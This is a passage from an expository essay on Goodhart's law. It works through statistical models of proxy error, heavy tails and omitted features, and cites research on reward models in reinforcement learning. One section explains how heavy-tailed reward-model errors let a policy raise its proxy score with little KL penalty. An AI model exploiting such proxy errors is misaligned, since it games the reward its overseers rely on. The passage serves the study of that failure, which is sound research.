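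Now suppose value and error both have tails proportional to e^(−√x). For a score of 100, an even split has a likelihood proportional to e^(−14.1). The likelihood that one of them contributes all 100 is proportional to e^(−10), about 60 times as high. A very high score therefore comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, with equal probability. If the error has the heavier tail, the score nearly always comes from error.

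Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, prove that selection can then achieve nothing in the limit. They assume that true value and error are independent, that true value has a finite mean, and that the error is *subexponential*. This roughly means that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so that when two such errors have a very large sum, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it. The chance of a true value above t must also shrink relative to the chance of an error above t, somewhat faster than 1/t. Under these conditions,

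E[U | V ≥ t] → E[U] as t → ∞.

The proof divides true values into four ranges, using a number h that grows much more slowly than the cut-off t. True values below −h become too rare to matter. Options with true values between h and t − h pass only if their error is also fairly large, and this combination is less likely than one huge error. True values above t − h are rare because true value has the lighter tail. Nearly all selected options therefore have true values between −h and h. The error's tail is almost flat between t − h and t + h, so true value barely affects whether these options pass. With the power law above and a cut-off of 1,000, an option worth 10 passes only 3% more often than one worth 0.

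If true values are normal, a single formula shows the effect of each kind of tail. Let f(v) again be the height of the distribution of scores. It is an average, over all possible errors, of the height of the bell curve for true values. The slope of that curve at u is −(u − μ)/σ_U² times its height, so

E[U | V = v] = μ − σ_U² · (d/dv) ln f(v).

This mirrors the Tweedie correction, which required normal errors instead of normal true values. When errors are normal, the slope of ln f steepens in proportion to the score, and expected true value rises linearly. When errors have exponential tails, the slope approaches a constant, and when they have power-law tails, it approaches zero.

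The next table applies this to charities whose true values have a mean of 0 and a spread of 100 lives per million dollars. All three kinds of error have a standard deviation of 200. The power-law errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has much heavier tails.

| Score | True value, normal error | True value, exponential tails | True value, power-law tails |
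|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 70 | 89 |
| 500 | 100 | 71 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 71 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 71 | 8 |

With power-law errors, expected true value peaks at about 90 lives, for scores near 350, and then falls towards zero as scores rise further. About one charity in 70,000 scores 5,000 or more with these errors, whereas practically none would with normal errors. A wide enough search therefore does little better than picking at random, although a narrower search would have helped.

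Independent errors can't make selection above a cut-off worse than random on average. Thomas and Kwa show this by holding the error fixed at some value e. Requiring a score V ≥ t then means requiring a true value U ≥ t − e, and options above any cut-off in true value are worth at least as much on average as the full set. This is true for every e, so it is true overall. It also holds for selecting the best of n, because an option's chance of being selected rises with its score. "Catastrophic" in their title means the whole gain disappears.

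They also prove a converse. If the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of an error above t as t grows, as it does for normal errors, then E[U | V > t] grows without limit for any true value that has a finite mean and no upper limit. Exponential tails narrowly fail this condition because the ratio of the two chances stays constant.

### Weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law

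In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same model by examining the correlation between proxy and target among the highest-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when this correlation approaches zero and *strong* when it becomes negative.

In their terms, even normal errors produce a very weak Goodhart's law. If the error's standard deviation is half that of the true values, the correlation between score and true value is 0.89 over all options, 0.53 among the top 1% by score and 0.35 among the top millionth. The correlation falls because the top scores lie close together. For someone choosing an option, the fall is less serious than it sounds, because each extra point of score still adds 0.8 points of true value on average, as it does everywhere else.

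If errors follow a power law, the correlation between score and true value can be negative among the options that pass a high cut-off. When the cut-off is so high that every option needs a large error to pass, worse options need larger errors. Power-law errors that exceed a high level tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level, so the worse options that pass also tend to score further above the cut-off.

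El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a cautious rule of thumb from their analysis of a goal with an upper limit and power-law errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, a chooser should take at least the top 49% of options. At a correlation of 0.99, the minimum is still 14%, and safely taking only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These limits don't apply to other distributions. In one of their own examples, both goal and error have power-law tails, and the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's. Under the rule, selection should be no stricter than the top 1 in 256. But selection starts to do harm only at about the top 1 in four million, and when the errors are normal, stricter selection always helps.

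Averaging several assessments only partly remedies heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the average has a tail as heavy as the heaviest among its parts. Suppose three independent assessors each have a 1/x³ chance of making an error above x. Their average error exceeds 10 about once in 9,000 cases, usually because one assessor was wildly wrong. The median error exceeds 10 only about once in 330,000 cases, because two assessors must be wrong at once. The median loses this advantage if the assessors share the same mistake.

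### When the true values have heavy tails

If true values have heavier tails than the errors, a very high score comes mostly from value rather than error. titotal tested this in the charity simulation by changing the distribution of true values while keeping the errors normal. A lopsided distribution, in which few charities did serious harm, hardly changed how much the winner's estimate overstated its effect. A heavy-tailed distribution reduced the overstatement so much that the estimate roughly matched the actual effect.

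The Tweedie correction explains the result. For true values with the same kind of power-law tail as above, the slope of ln f is about −4/v at high scores, so the average overstatement is about 4σ_ε²/v. With an error standard deviation of 50, a charity that scores 1,000 is overrated by about 10 lives on average, compared with 200 in the normal model. When the tail is a power law, the best charity is so far ahead that ordinary errors can't lift another charity above it.

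It is hard to know which case applies. titotal showed three distributions that look nearly the same in the middle but have very different tails, and the tails determine the outcome of a search. We could learn almost nothing about the best charity in a million from the known results of a few dozen.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the learned reward models of the previous case have heavy-tailed errors. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. They hope a model that stays close to the old one will not exploit the proxy's errors.

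The paper proves that heavy tails make this penalty ineffective. If scores have the power-law tail 1/x³, a model could score above a million once in every 100,000 answers and otherwise behave as before. This raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL of only about 0.0003. Even rarer, higher scores would reduce the KL further. If true reward has a light tail, a KL this small leaves its average almost unchanged. Training needn't find such a model, but the penalty doesn't rule it out. By contrast, if errors are light-tailed and independent and true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes true reward grow without limit.

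Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. True reward was unknown, so they could measure only the tail of the score. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random strings and the larger model's scores on Llama's text were approximately normal. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

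Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched directly for strings that the larger model rated highly. The Llama model was extremely unlikely to produce the best one. Producing it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35, the same as picking the best of about 1.7 million answers, but would raise the average score by only 0.03.

This is moderate evidence against heavy tails in those two models, which are small and old by current standards. A sample of 16,000 is too small to show one-in-a-billion outcomes, and the direct search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. A light-tailed score usually implies a light-tailed error, but the error may still depend on true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it does, and suggest this is the likely reason for the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

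Developers can also cap the proxy to remove its heavy tail, but this works badly when the target itself is heavy-tailed. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading program with a capped reward would get the same reward however far a gain or loss went beyond the cap.

### Errors whose size depends on true value

Light-tailed error does not guarantee a gain in true value if the size of the error depends on true value. A comment on the work of Thomas and Kwa gives an example, which Kwa and colleagues repeat in a footnote. True values are standard normal. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The score is unbiased for every option. According to the comment and the footnote, expected true value tends to 0 as the cut-off rises.

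The limit is actually 1. At a high score t, an option worth t with no error has a likelihood proportional to e^(−t²/2). An ordinary option worth u with an error of t − u has one proportional to

exp( −u²/2 − (t − u)²/8 ) = exp( −t²/8 + tu/4 − 5u²/8 ).

This falls much more slowly as t grows, so almost all very high scores belong to ordinary options. Among them, the factor e^(tu/4) increasingly favours larger values of u, up to the maximum of 1. The limit would be 0 only if selection left the ordinary options' true values unchanged, as it does with heavy-tailed error, but a normal tail falls too steeply for that.

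Correcting the limit doesn't solve the chooser's problem. The table compares the example with the basic model, in which each option's error is independent and has a variance of 4.

| Score | True value, same error variance for all | True value, error only between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.91 |

With a million options, the winner in the second case scores about 10 but is worth about 0.55, while the best option is worth 4.9. If every option had the larger error, the winner would be worth 2.2. Measuring the best options perfectly makes the choice worse because errors can no longer raise their scores above those of overrated ordinary options.

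The σ_ε√(2 ln n) bound still holds here. No option's error has a standard deviation above 2, so regret can be at most 10.5, and the actual regret is about 4.3. The bound is compatible with losing almost all of the best option's advantage.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find that when goal and error are both light-tailed, dependence between them does not change the nature of the Goodhart effect. This fits the example if "nature" means the correlation among top scores, which tends to zero in both columns of the table. But someone choosing an option would care that expected true value grows without limit in one column and never passes 1 in the other. They also give an example, with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, in which optimising further does harm.

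Giving all options the same error variance isn't enough either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but worse options have heavier error tails. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. This happens because a vast search depends on extremely large errors, and variance mostly describes errors of ordinary size.

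### Long plans and unfamiliar options

Several people who replied to the 2025 post raised similar doubts, objecting that real errors are not normal. One of them added that mistakes accumulate over many steps. For example, someone who turns a little too quickly is slightly off balance, makes the next movement from a worse position, and may fall and break a hip a second later. The poster asked where the argument assumed a single step.

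If each option is a complete plan, the bound can grow in proportion to the number of steps. With ten choices at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ plans, and the bound is 21σ_ε, where σ_ε is the standard deviation of the error in a whole plan's score. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, σ_ε is 10 and the bound is 215. The example of the fall also conflicts with the assumption of normal error, because a score that overlooks the fall is wrong by far more than a bell curve fitted to uneventful walking would allow.

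Another reply repeated a slogan that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. In the usual examples, a proxy works well among familiar options but is not even roughly right elsewhere. The normal model does not capture this failure because it assumes errors average zero everywhere.

A small change to the model shows how such a failure could stay hidden. Let true values and errors both be standard normal, except that the proxy overrates one option in a billion by an extra 10 points. A search over a million options will almost never include any of these, and its winner is worth 3.4 on average. A search over a trillion will include about a thousand, and one of them will almost certainly win, with an average true value of 2.3. The best-scoring of the other options would have been worth 5.0 on average. Earlier tests on millions of options would have supported the normal model.

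Search can also reach unfamiliar options because a system changes the people who use it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation program whose users become attached to what they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this effect but had a correlation of 0.8 with users' satisfaction. Among 100,000 versions of the program, the one with the highest proxy score had a satisfaction score of 986, while the best possible choice had 56,539. Their satisfaction formula exaggerates this gap because it scores an almost perfect match a thousand times as high as a fairly close one.

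The poster accepted that normal error was a strong assumption and not the usual case. It still seemed a more realistic target than almost no error, because the error only needs to have almost no tails. The poster later edited the post to answer its question with "It's bad", adding that it is still useful to know exactly when.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can fail even without noise. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which value depends on several features of the world and the proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another.

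In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y, true value is x + y, and the limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x and y at least 0.

The best outcome is x = y = 3.32, with a true value of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is x alone, the highest possible proxy is x = 4.25, which leaves y = 0 and a true value of 4.25. Most of the loss comes at the end, when raising x from 4 to 4.25 lowers y from 2 to 0 and reduces the true value by 1.75.

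Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, reducing it would free resources that could be used to increase a counted feature. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not already have been at its maximum.

Independent noise can't represent this. It raises an option's score by luck, whatever the option's true value, and selecting on an independently noisy score is never worse on average than choosing at random. Here the error is −y, so pushing the proxy to its limit produces exactly the outcomes with the smallest y. The dairy index similarly left out fertility, but in a jointly normal model fertility fell at a constant rate as milk yield rose. In Neth's example, each further gain in x reduces y by more than the previous one did.

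Whether this leaves people worse off depends on where they started. If they start at x = y = 3, with a true value of 6, spare resources first let x rise to 3.58 without any loss of beauty. True value rises to 6.58 and then falls to 4.25. If they start at x = y = 2, with a true value of 4, the same final outcome is a slight improvement. The final outcome's regret is 2.39 in both cases. Neth calls this regret "ideal proxy loss" to distinguish it from the loss relative to the starting point.

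Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that true value can fall to any level if the omitted features can fall far enough. Neth replies that these features might not be able to fall that far, and that the argument's mathematical condition excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and reducing it to that minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy must then leave things worse than they were at the start. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of publications might gain at first, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all significant ones.

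This argument concerns only the end of the search. It can't be used to work out how quickly the search gets there, or how much optimisation is safe before true value starts to fall. It also assumes that the optimiser controls the omitted features and can always exchange them for counted ones. That may not be true of a foundation choosing among thirty existing charities, but it is more plausible for a system that designs its own options.

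Neth considers two remedies: changing which features the proxy counts as optimisation proceeds, and stopping when things get worse. The first requires measuring the features that people left out because they were hard to measure. The second requires only knowing whether true value is rising or falling, but that is also difficult if the harm appears late or could have other causes. Unlike the shrinkage correction, neither remedy can rely on the proxy scores alone, because a world with no beauty left can have the same score as one with plenty.
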